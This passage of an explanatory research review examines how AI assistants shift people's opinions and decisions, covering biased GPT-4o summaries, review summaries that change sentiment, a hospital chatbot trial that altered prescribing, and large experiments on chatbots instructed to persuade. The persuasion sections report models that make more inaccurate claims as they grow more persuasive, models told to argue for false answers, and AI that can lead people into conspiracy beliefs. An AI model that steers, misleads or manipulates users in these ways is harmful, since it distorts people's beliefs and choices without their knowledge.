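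Researchers recruited 1,912 people, matched to the American population on several characteristics, and had them read about two events. In the Seattle General Strike of 1919, 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. In the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, students campaigned for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour. One group read summaries from Wikipedia, and another read summaries by GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model, which the researchers had asked to write as a historian and teacher. Two more groups read GPT-4o summaries with a deliberately liberal or conservative framing. All the AI summaries were factually accurate.

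After each summary, readers answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Source of the summary | Average opinion (1–5) | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, no political instruction | 3.57 | +0.10 |
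| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 |

(The differences come from unrounded averages.)

The model's default lean shifted readers' opinions by a tenth of a point, about half as much as a deliberate liberal framing did. That is equivalent to 2.5 points on a 0–100 scale, about a fifth of the shift reported for biased autocomplete. The difference is weak evidence that writing changes opinions more than reading does, because the two experiments also differed in their topics and in how strongly the text leaned.

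The effect of the default summaries is statistically fragile. When Shu and colleagues analysed liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, they found no significant effect in any group, and a further analysis gave moderate evidence that there was none. This does not overturn the overall finding, because small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups. The liberal framing moved all three groups by about 0.2 points, while the conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives.

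Two events are also a small sample to generalise from. The researchers partly addressed this by generating summaries of other events, including anti-union protests and race riots against Black Americans. GPT-4o tended to frame those in a liberal way too, even when it wasn't told to write as a historian. The researchers did not test how readers responded to these summaries, and other models may lean more, less or differently.

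The experiment estimated how opinions change when readers switch from Wikipedia to GPT-4o, which is the relevant comparison for the many people making that switch. Wikipedia's articles have their own emphases, so they are not a neutral baseline, and the experiment does not show which source is fairer.

In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell calls the effects "modest" but thinks they could compound for people who often ask chatbots for facts. The experiment measured one reading session, so this is still a conjecture.

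### Summaries that change the tone of a review

We can judge whether a summary is neutral by comparing it with the original text. Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) at the University of California San Diego did this in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*. They had language models summarise texts such as product reviews and news interviews, then checked whether each summary was more positive or negative than the original. On average across the models, the tone changed in 26.42% of cases.

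To test whether such changes affect buyers, the researchers recruited 70 people to read either original reviews or summaries of reviews for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. People who read summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, against 52% for the original reviews, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*. The university describes customers as "32% more likely" to buy, but the gap is 32 percentage points. In relative terms, readers of summaries were about 62% more likely to say they would buy (84 ÷ 52 ≈ 1.62).

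The researchers picked examples with extreme changes of tone, so these figures do not describe typical summaries. They told a reviewer of *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* that every summary in the test had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. The experiment therefore measures how much a badly distorted summary affects a shopper who reads it.

An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), reports how often summaries of 1,000 electronics reviews changed a review's sentiment, and in which direction. For each of the four models tested, only about 4% of summaries turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. A larger share, between 7% and 23%, turned a positive review neutral or, occasionally, negative.

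We can combine the two sets of figures in a rough calculation. If 4% of summaries raise buying intentions by 32 pp and the rest have no effect, the average rise is

0.04 × 32 pp ≈ 1.3 pp

Toned-down summaries presumably discourage some buyers, so the average effect of all summaries could be smaller than this or even negative. The experiment therefore doesn't show that AI summaries in general make people buy more. But the seller of a particular headset may still be greatly affected by whether its summary is too positive or too negative.

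The 4% figure is uncertain. The team used another language model to label the tone of each text, and in their check its labels matched the reviewers' star ratings 92% of the time. The 8% error rate is twice the rate of reversals, so some of the apparent reversals may be labelling mistakes.

The gap between 84% and 52% is too large to be due to chance, but the researchers probably overstate how precisely they measured it. Their test statistic of 78 is higher than 70 people could produce with one yes-or-no answer each, so each person must have judged several products. The test treats those answers as independent, but a person who likes shopping may have said yes to every product. The researchers also found that the price people were willing to pay rose by 4.5%, using a method that accounts for repeated answers from the same person.

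A reviewer also objected that the team had not compared the models with human summarisers, who change the tone of texts too. Alessa and colleagues agreed that they could not say which is worse, but argued that shops use AI on a scale no human staff could match, so the practical question is whether the models' errors are acceptable. Their participants spent no money, and nobody had instructed the models to sell anything, unlike in the sponsored-book experiment covered in a later section.

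### Patients who asked a chatbot before seeing a doctor

The hospital experiment goes further than any of these because the outcome was a professional's decision. Only the patient talked to the chatbot, so a bias in its answers had to influence the patient and then the doctor who wrote the prescription before it appeared in the records.

The hospital is in Sichuan Province, in south-western China, and handles about 900 outpatient visits a day. Patients book directly with a specialist, without a family doctor to advise them first, and a consultation lasts about nine minutes. Many patients are from rural areas, and 44% of those in the experiment were farmers. Chen and colleagues expected few patients to be using AI already, which would make the effect of offering it easier to see.

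The experiment ran from 2 June to 3 July 2025 and covered patients who booked online. It randomly assigned 117 doctors to an exposed group and 62 to an unexposed group. A random half of the bookings with exposed doctors came with the offer of the chatbot, and none of the bookings with unexposed doctors did. There were three sets of completed visits: 5,828 with the offer, 5,838 with the same doctors but no offer, and 6,010 with unexposed doctors. Because the first two sets had the same doctors, a difference between them can't come from one doctor being stricter than another.

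Patients offered the chatbot received a personal link as soon as they booked, on average about a day before the visit, and the hospital sent a message encouraging them to use it. The chatbot asked them to describe their symptoms, gave general medical information, and reminded them throughout that it was no substitute for a doctor.

### What the chatbot told them

Chen and colleagues analysed 1,192 exchanges, each with one message from a patient and one reply. Two-thirds of the patients' messages described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis or cause. The researchers used GPT-4o to record whether each reply recommended a treatment or test and whether it included any caution.

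| Subject | Patient raised it | Chatbot raised it | Of the chatbot's mentions: recommended without caution | With any caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 8.5% | 58.2% | 94.5% | 3.3% |
| General medicines | 11.4% | 58.9% | 19.1% | 69.7% |
| Traditional Chinese Medicine | 0.8% | 11.0% | 3.8% | 90.8% |
| Antibiotics | 0.1% | 18.2% | 7.8% | 87.6% |

The first two columns of figures also show that patients hardly ever mentioned antibiotics, while the chatbot brought them up in nearly a fifth of its replies. Most of those replies cautioned against them. A patient who asked about a sore throat could therefore leave with a view on antibiotics that they had not sought.

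The researchers also sent the patients' opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All six recommended tests without caution in 92% to 99% of mentions. They varied much more on medicines, recommending them without caution in 10% to 56% of mentions. Chen and colleagues argue that models would not differ so widely if they simply reflected the medical evidence, so the strength of the caution must come from design choices. Their conclusion is plausible, but differences in training text could also produce some of the variation. The models' agreement on tests is arguably more important for patients, because switching to another assistant would not have removed the encouragement to get tested.

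### What happened at the visit

The share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points. Part of this drop came from Traditional Chinese Medicine, which fell by 2.2 points, and antibiotics, which fell by 1.5 points. Testing rose by 2.7 points.

These small percentages still add up to many decisions. Around two-thirds of outpatients at this hospital book online, or about 600 a day. If the hospital offered the chatbot to all of them and the effects stayed the same, about 28 fewer visits a day would end with a prescription and about 16 more would include a test.

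The effects depended heavily on the doctor. Among doctors who said that outside medical knowledge brought by patients was "very helpful", the offer cut prescriptions by about 10 percentage points (pp) and raised testing by about 9 pp. Among the other doctors, prescriptions fell by 3.5 pp and testing barely changed. Prescriptions for Traditional Chinese Medicine and antibiotics also fell most among doctors who had prescribed them most often before the experiment.

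This pattern helps explain how the chatbot's advice affected what doctors prescribed. Chen and colleagues found the increase among welcoming doctors, which fits better with doctors going along with what patients asked for than with doctors ordering extra tests to protect themselves against patients who seemed well informed and ready to complain. If doctors had been protecting themselves, we would expect the increase to be at least as large among wary doctors. In a survey that only a minority of patients answered, 81% of chatbot users said they had told their doctor about using it.

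### How 27 points among users become 4.6 overall

Patients used the chatbot before 998 of the 5,828 visits for which they had the offer, or 17.1%. The effect of the offer is an average over users and non-users:

effect of the offer = (share who used it × effect on users) + (share who did not × effect on non-users)

4.6 pp ≈ (0.17 × 27 pp) + (0.83 × 0 pp)

That means about 46 fewer prescriptions per 1,000 visits with the offer, and the whole reduction came from the 171 visits in which the patient had used the chatbot.

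The experiment measured the 4.6 and the 17%. Chen and colleagues inferred the 27, which depends on the zero in the second bracket, the assumption that the offer makes no difference to patients who don't take it up. Economists call this assumption the exclusion restriction. It could fail if the hospital's message prompted some patients who never opened the link to think harder about their symptoms, or to ask a relative or a different chatbot.

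A small failure would matter because there were nearly five times as many non-users as users. Suppose the message alone had lowered prescriptions among non-users by just 1 pp. They would then account for 0.83 pp of the overall drop, leaving less for the chatbot to explain:

(4.6 − 0.83) ÷ 0.17 ≈ 22 pp

So each percentage point of change among non-users lowers the estimate for users by about 5 pp. The 27 pp estimate may be too high. More than four in five conversations had only one question and one reply, and a single reply would have to be very influential to stop more than a quarter of patients from leaving with a prescription. But the replies were personal, they came a day before a very short consultation, and many patients had little other advice. Sampling error alone leaves a range of about 19 to 34 pp.

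The 4.6-percentage-point estimate does not depend on the exclusion restriction, but it would change if a different share of patients took up the offer.

### Spending, doctors' habits and later visits

The average visit cost 206 yuan before insurance. Spending on Traditional Chinese Medicine fell by about 2 yuan a visit and on other medicines by about 5, while spending on tests rose by about 6. These changes roughly cancel out, and Chen and colleagues found no significant change in the total. But their estimate is compatible with a rise or fall of up to 14 yuan, or about 7%, so the study could have missed a modest saving or extra cost.

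The doctors did not start treating their other patients differently, and the difference between exposed and unexposed doctors disappeared as soon as the experiment ended. The doctors seem to have responded to the patient in front of them without concluding that they had been prescribing too much.

That result may not hold where assistants are more common. Only half of the exposed doctors' online patients were offered the chatbot, and 17% of those accepted, so about one in twelve had used it. A doctor who hears the same doubts about antibiotics from half of their patients might start to prescribe differently for everyone. A later section covers how influence spreads from person to person.

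Some of the effect on patients may have lasted. Chen and colleagues followed them from October to December 2025, three to six months after the experiment and long after their links had expired. Those who had originally had the offer came back to the hospital about as often as the others, and the earlier difference in prescriptions had disappeared. But their visits were still 1.6 pp more likely to include a diagnostic test, compared with 3.6 pp at the same patients' first visits during the experiment, which would mean that a little under half of that difference remained.

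The evidence for a lasting effect on testing is suggestive at best, as the researchers say. The estimate is marginally significant, and the range of plausible values includes zero. If the effect is real, patients may have consulted other AI tools or learned to ask for tests. The cause could also be purely medical, since a test in June can reveal something that calls for another test in October, even if the patient has forgotten the chatbot.

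### Why the researchers do not say whether patients gained

Chen and colleagues know which treatments patients received but not which they needed. Some of the missing prescriptions, particularly for antibiotics, would probably have been unnecessary, but others might have helped. An extra test may catch a disease early, or it may cost money, keep the patient waiting for a morning and find nothing.

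The closest thing to a health outcome in the records is whether patients returned to the hospital within two weeks. Patients with the offer were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return, from a base of 16%, but the result is only marginally significant, and not even that under a stricter statistical method. It is also ambiguous, since patients might have stayed away because the first visit had solved the problem or because they felt well enough informed to manage by themselves.

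Patients' and doctors' opinions of the visit are also inconclusive. Among surveyed patients, about 84.5% of those with the offer said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% of the others. Those with the offer were also slightly less satisfied with the consultation, but exposed doctors were more likely to report that patients described their symptoms clearly. Only 13% of patients answered the survey, and the hospital's records show no difference between the groups in how many bought the medicines or completed the tests their doctors had ordered. Even if fewer patients did follow the advice, that could be good or bad, depending on whether the advice was sound.

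To find out whether patients benefited, researchers would have to check the missing prescriptions against each patient's diagnosis and look at the results of the additional tests. They would also have to follow patients' health for more than two weeks.

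## How persuasive conversational AI is when told to persuade

In the experiments on ordinary help, the assistant was completing an essay or explaining symptoms, and any influence was a by-product. Other researchers instruct a chatbot to change people's minds on a given question and measure how far it succeeds. These studies have had far more participants and mostly cover political questions. They give a good idea of how persuasive an AI system can be when persuasion is the only purpose of the conversation.

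### The standard experiment

A participant reads a statement about policy and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100. They then exchange typed messages with a chatbot told to argue for the statement, and rate their agreement again. Researchers randomly assign other participants to a control group, which either has no conversation or chats with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

Suppose both groups start at an average of 45. Afterwards the first group averages 57 and the control group 47:

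persuasion effect = 57 − 47 = 10 pp

The first group's ratings rose by 12 points. The control group's ratings rose by 2 points even though it heard no arguments, perhaps because people answer differently the second time they see a question, so 2 of the first group's 12 points can't be attributed to the chatbot.

Some researchers report the share of people who support the policy instead of the average rating. Somebody who goes from 45 to 55 then counts as a new supporter, while somebody who goes from 5 to 40 doesn't. Both results come in percentage points, so they are easy to compare by mistake.

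### What makes a chatbot more persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues describe the largest experiments of this kind in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025). Between December 2024 and May 2025, they had 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talk to one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid. The average effect across all the versions tested was 9.4 percentage points.

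The researchers then looked for whatever made some versions more persuasive than others.

| Change to the chatbot | Effect without the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Telling it to argue with facts and evidence | 8.3 pp | +2.3 pp |
| Selecting its most persuasive reply at each turn (open models) | 7.3 pp | +2.3 pp |
| Selecting its most persuasive reply at each turn (commercial models) | 9.8 pp | +0.6 pp |
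| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 10.6 pp | +1.6 pp |
| Giving it personal information about the user | 8.5 pp | +0.4 pp |

The first row comes from a comparison of eight sets of instructions for the model. The simplest was just to be as persuasive as possible. Others were to use psychological techniques, such as telling stories or appealing to the user's moral values. The instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, and some of the psychological techniques did worse than the simplest instruction. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues point out that such techniques might work better for human persuaders, for example if people find AI less empathetic.

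The reply selection in the next two rows is a form of *post-training*, the stage when developers also adjust models with human ratings. The team used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change the user's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the system sent the one predicted to change the user's mind most. Training a model to imitate 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations produced no significant gain in persuasiveness.

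With this method, a small, freely downloadable model went from about 6 pp to 9 pp and matched a much larger commercial one. In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, Hackenburg stresses that very small, widely available models can become as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. That would let people with little money use highly persuasive AI. But the model that selected the replies was itself a version of GPT-4o, trained on tens of thousands of paid conversations, so the complete system cost more than the small chatbot alone.

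Model size mattered less than many people had feared. Bigger models were reliably more persuasive when the researchers had adjusted them all in the same way, but size made no clear difference among commercial models, which companies adjust in their own undisclosed ways. The researchers estimated that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 percentage points of persuasion. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two are probably the same size. A developer could therefore make its assistant considerably more persuasive in a routine update.

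Personal information added less than half a point on average, and never more than one point, whether the model received only the person's initial view and reasons or also details such as age and party. This is reassuring for anyone worried about campaigns that buy personal data. But the chatbot in every version could read and respond to what the user wrote, so the experiment measured only what personal information adds to that, and doesn't show that tailoring is useless.

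When the researchers combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated an effect of 15.9 percentage points overall and about 26 percentage points among people who had initially disagreed with the statement.

### What happens to accuracy

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also checked 466,769 factual claims the models made, using an AI system with web search whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% as accurate. The share was lower where the models were more persuasive. For example, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

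The most persuasive settings increased both the number of claims and the proportion of errors:

average version: 5.6 claims × 16% inaccurate ≈ 1 inaccurate claim per conversation

most persuasive version: 22.5 claims × 30% inaccurate ≈ 7 inaccurate claims per conversation

So a user of the most persuasive version would receive roughly seven times as many false claims and three times as many accurate ones.

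The falsehoods don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Telling one model to make up its evidence didn't make it more persuasive, though this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all the experiments, inaccurate claims also had no extra effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. David Rand, a senior researcher on the project, told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth". A likelier explanation for the falsehoods is that a model pushed to produce more and more evidence runs out of good evidence and starts to give bad evidence.

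### AI against expert persuaders

An effect of 10 percentage points is hard to judge without knowing how persuasive a person could be in the same chat. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations, held between October 2025 and May 2026. Participants typed messages to a human or an AI system without being told which. The AI systems included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and in the three experiments on political opinions they were all instructed to argue using facts.

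| Human persuaders | Effect on opinions | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 people from a survey website | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |

The humans had good reasons to try hard, and many were experienced persuaders. The tournament had begun with 1,154 contestants. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the ten policy positions that everybody argued for, and spent about eight paid hours researching them. The canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 fundraising conversations, earned £140 an hour. Each group could also win prizes, up to £1,000 for the best performers in the last three groups.

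No individual person reliably did better than the AI average. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

Forty-three of the debaters then came back for two four-hour coaching sessions. They could chat with the AI system that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their own past conversations. Afterwards they made about 54% more factual claims, but the improvement in their results, 1 pp, was too small to distinguish from chance. Comparing the debaters only with the AI systems in the same experiment, the researchers put AI's lead at 6.0 pp before coaching and 4.1 pp after it. (The 4.6 pp in the table uses AI results from three experiments together.)

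The lead disappeared when the researchers made AI reply more slowly and briefly. In the first experiment, a debater's reply had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds to write, while AI had produced 294 words almost instantly. The researchers therefore made some AI systems wait about 92 seconds and keep their messages to about 55 words. These systems did no better than the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 pp and a plausible range from −1.7 to +1.6.

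So AI's advantage in this experiment came from writing more, and faster. Its arguments and wording were not detectably better than the debaters'. Since the restriction changed length and speed together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

The setting also suited AI. Human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared answers or type while waiting for a reply, and professional canvassers who usually work face to face couldn't use their voices or facial expressions. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that their persuaders were strangers to the participants, so AI might have less of an advantage over a friend or a family doctor.

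### When persuasion costs money

In the last experiment, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues measured donations, which are harder to make than moving a slider. They paid participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Before deciding how much to give, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. A control group had an unrelated conversation.

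Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7p more, and people who had talked to Claude gave about 21p more. This time, Claude was instructed to explain what a donation achieves. The researchers chose this approach because earlier work had found that conversations packed with general information were less effective at prompting political action, and that a change in someone's opinion may not predict what they do.

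The donation is better evidence of influence than a rating, since participants gave up real money. But the sum was small, they had only just received it, and they could give it without getting out a bank card. It is therefore weak evidence of whether AI could persuade somebody to set up a monthly payment.

### Does the number of claims explain it?

Both teams think AI persuades mainly by making many factual claims. In the *Science* experiments, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 percentage points more persuasion, and differences in the number of claims could account for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions.

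The comparison with experts fits this account. The AI made about 37 claims per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 when limited to human length and speed. Participants rated the restricted AI about 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower on enjoyment and feeling understood. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI had no clear advantage over humans.

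Extra claims probably bring diminishing returns. When AI's claims dropped from 37 to 12, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 pp, or about 0.17 pp per claim, which is little more than half the rate in the *Science* experiments. Across 13 groups of humans and AI systems, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found a close fit to a pattern in which each doubling of the number of claims adds the same amount of persuasion, so going from 10 claims to 20 adds as much as going from 20 to 40.

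The data fit several explanations for why the number of claims would matter. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list might be more likely to include an argument that a particular person cares about. Or people might take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims. This last possibility would be the most worrying, because padding would then work as well as evidence. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so participants weren't filtering out the errors, but we can't tell from this whether they weighed the claims or went by the length of the list.

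None of the experiments varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. An instruction to use more facts also changes the tone and leaves less room for questions. Slowing the AI down also gives the user more time to think of objections. Researchers could isolate the effect of quantity by comparing conversations of equal length and pace that differ only in the number of distinct claims.

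Some evidence also goes against this account. In their comparison of models released in 2025, introduced earlier, Chen, Kalla and Le gave the chatbots the same instruction to use facts and evidence, copied word for word, and found no overall benefit. It helped Claude and Grok slightly but cut GPT-5's effect from 20 to 11 percentage points. Conversations that relied more on explicit sources and numbers changed people's minds no more than others did. The largest changes occurred in conversations where the chatbot urged users to take some action, such as calling a representative, though a chatbot may be more likely to suggest action to someone who is already being persuaded.

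Their experiments covered only two policies, and they rated how prominent the evidence was but did not count claims. Newer models may also offer plenty of facts without prompting, in which case telling them to supply more would only make them tedious. The number of claims explains well why AI is more persuasive than human typists, but it less reliably predicts which of two modern chatbots will be more persuasive.

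### Voters and conspiracy theories

People usually hold firmer views about presidential candidates than about individual policies. For an experiment published in *Nature*, Lin and colleagues recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election and randomly assigned each to a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). The conversation had three rounds and took about six minutes (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, 2025). The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale.

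Similar chatbots in Canada and Poland moved supporters of the other side by up to 10 points, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). The effects also reached double figures in Massachusetts, where the chatbots argued about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025). This pattern would make sense if people are easier to persuade on subjects they know less about, since few Americans in 2024 had much left to learn about Trump. Rand, who also worked on this study, told Scientific American that the findings challenge the idea that it is exceedingly hard to change people's minds about politics. The US presidential result challenges that idea less than the others do.

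About one in 25 American participants and one in ten Canadian and Polish participants reported a different voting intention after talking to a chatbot told to persuade them, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, but nobody checked how they then voted.

Here too the chatbots were more persuasive when they used evidence than when they used other approaches, and when they discussed policy rather than personality. Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although every chatbot had instructions to stick to the facts. Vargiu and Nai suggest that the cause may be an imbalance in the information the models contain. If so, a campaign using such chatbots could mislead voters unintentionally.

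Evidence can also shift conspiracy beliefs, which seem almost immune to it. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and had GPT-4 answer their particular reasons with counter-evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop was still detectable two months later. Many psychologists had thought that such beliefs met emotional needs and that facts would not change them.

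Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite a later paper by Costello and others, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), as evidence that AI can lead people into conspiracy theories as well as out of them. This weakens the hope that AI might be especially good at spreading truth, since a model's ability to answer someone's specific doubts does not depend on which side it argues for.

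### Against advertisements and written messages

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, found that reading a message written by AI was enough to change people's attitudes, even on polarised subjects such as a ban on assault weapons. To find out what conversation adds, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word message instead of talking to the chatbot.

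| Model | Reading a message | Having a conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.1 pp | 9.0 pp |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.9 pp | 10.5 pp |

A message that takes about a minute to read thus had two-thirds of the effect of a conversation many times as long. The remaining third may come from the extra material in the conversations rather than the back-and-forth. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither interaction nor tailoring was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. Their experiments were smaller, so they could have missed a gain of 3 percentage points.

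Chen, Kalla and Le compared chatbots with political videos of 30 to 60 seconds. On whether illegal immigrants should qualify for lower, in-state college fees, the video raised the share of supporters by 13.5 percentage points (pp), and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 pp on average. On the minimum wage, chatbots arguing against an increase moved opinion by 13.6 pp, compared with an estimated 5.9 pp for a video. The second comparison is weaker because the video failed to load, so the researchers adapted a figure from an earlier experiment.

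The same researchers tested newer models in November 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 and Gemini 3 at around 15 and Grok 4 at 11.8. These figures are changes in the share of supporters, so they don't show that the newer models were more persuasive than those in the British experiments. All four were more persuasive when arguing for the liberal side. That could reflect the models or the participants, because each chatbot always argued against its user's existing view, so the arguments for each side were tested on different people.

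The chatbots also took up more of people's time than the video advertisements did. A typical conversation lasted seven turns, and the chatbot wrote over 600 words. The advertisements may well have been more persuasive per minute of attention.

The advertisement's result is a reason for some caution about all these numbers. Vargiu and Nai put the realistic effect of political advertising on how people vote at less than one percentage point, yet in the survey a single video persuaded 13.5% of the audience to support a policy. Opinions on a policy are easier to change than votes, but part of the gap must also come from the survey conditions, in which people watch to the end, hear nothing from the other side and answer straight away. Those conditions favour chatbots too, so the comparisons between persuaders are more trustworthy than the absolute sizes. Multiplying 10 or 20 pp by the number of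 people who use AI would give a total that is far too high.

### From open persuasion to a slight lean

These experiments measure what happens when one party is trying to persuade and the other is paid to stay for six to fifteen minutes. An everyday assistant usually isn't told to persuade and may give arguments on both sides, and its user may leave after one reply. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate the influence of ordinary use. Even the effects of deliberate persuasion shrank a great deal over the following months, as a later section describes.

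These results also aren't a strict upper limit on a chatbot's influence in ordinary use. The American voters knew that the chatbot would try to change their minds, which may have made them more resistant than someone who only wants a post tidied. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics and was less persuasive when people thought it was politically biased.

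In experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, biased autocomplete shifted users' views by the equivalent of 12 or 13 points out of 100, although it never openly argued for anything. AI achieved roughly the same shift against the debaters, but the topics and participants were different, so the match may be a coincidence. In both cases, the researchers had made the output firmly one-sided. When Shu and colleagues used the lean that GPT-4o already had, readers' views shifted by only 2.5 points. How one-sided the text is may matter more than whether users can see that it is meant to persuade.

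If people respond to the amount of information they receive, an ordinary assistant could influence them without using persuasive techniques. It already gives long answers with plenty of facts, and it has to choose which facts to include. AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) warns that even arguments made of accurate claims "can still mislead by omission". The experiments tested deliberate persuasion, so the claim that ordinary assistants shift opinions this way is an inference.

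## Whether people notice the steering and correct for it

In most of the persuasion experiments, people talked to a chatbot once and never found out whether it had told them the truth. Someone who uses the same assistant every day has more evidence to judge it by. If its advice keeps turning out badly, or keeps favouring one company's products, they could learn to discount it, and the experiments would then overstate its influence on regular users. To correct for a bias, users have to notice it, judge its size and rely on the assistant less. General suspicion is not enough, and warnings about bias did not help the people who wrote with biased autocomplete.

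### Learning from an assistant's mistakes

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people adjust to an assistant's track record. Participants first answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and said how confident they were. One question was whether a billiard ball is smoother than the Earth would be at the same size. The questions were hard enough that students in a trial run got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing.

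Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor", for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The advisor was usually a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer, whether or not it was true. Over the first four conversations, the advisor was right every time for some participants, wrong every time for others and, in some experiments, right half the time for a third group. In the fifth conversation the advisor always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer.

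In the first experiment, participants saw the correct answer after every conversation. In the second, they never saw it. In the third, a randomly chosen group got this feedback and the rest did not.

| Experiment | Feedback | Switched when the assistant had always been right | Switched when it had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | 90% | 89% |
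| 3 (conversations only) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 (conversations only) | No | 38% | 48% |

People learned to distrust a consistently wrong assistant only when they saw the right answers. Without that feedback, four errors in a row made no detectable difference to how often the assistant persuaded people. In the second experiment, it was as persuasive as an assistant that had always been right. In the third, it persuaded 48% of people, against 38% for the accurate assistant, but that gap could easily be chance.

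Participants were easier to persuade in the first two experiments because the last question was one they felt unsure about. In the third, the last question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the assistant always argued for a false answer. Their confidence averaged 95%, and only about 3% would have switched by chance. Yet nearly half of those who had dealt with a consistently wrong assistant and received no feedback gave up a correct answer, even though they had been told that the assistant might be wrong and that they should think critically.

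Feedback only partly helped people correct for bad advice. In the first experiment, people who had just watched the assistant fail four times rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% still took its advice on a question they were unsure about. They presumably thought a poor adviser was better than a guess, but if an adviser is always wrong, it makes more sense to pick the other answer.

Jones and colleagues found that people relied heavily on the assistant from the first conversation. The researchers had expected them to start out wary and trust it more as it proved reliable. People's trust fell when they saw the assistant fail, so a user who never sees a failure has no particular reason to become more careful.

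Some people noticed errors but went on trusting the assistant. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, people without feedback who disagreed with the assistant switched to its answer 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 48% when it didn't. So they could often resist a false claim about something they felt sure of. But those who had seen only false claims were just as easy to persuade at the end. Jones and colleagues suggest that they were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to decide that the assistant was unreliable.

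People also struggled to say why an assistant was wrong. Those who had seen one fail repeatedly thought it was about as likely that someone had told it to mislead them as that it had made honest mistakes. This matters for steering because users who suspect a motive will ask what the answer left out, in addition to checking the facts as they would if they suspected a mistake.

### Human advisers, bare hints and flattery

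In the third experiment, about half of the 420 participants got a single message stating the assistant's answer instead of a conversation. Only 17% switched in response to these hints, compared with 42% after a conversation. With feedback, 25% of people followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. So people seem to learn how often a source is right whether or not they have a conversation with it, and the conversation adds its own persuasive effect.

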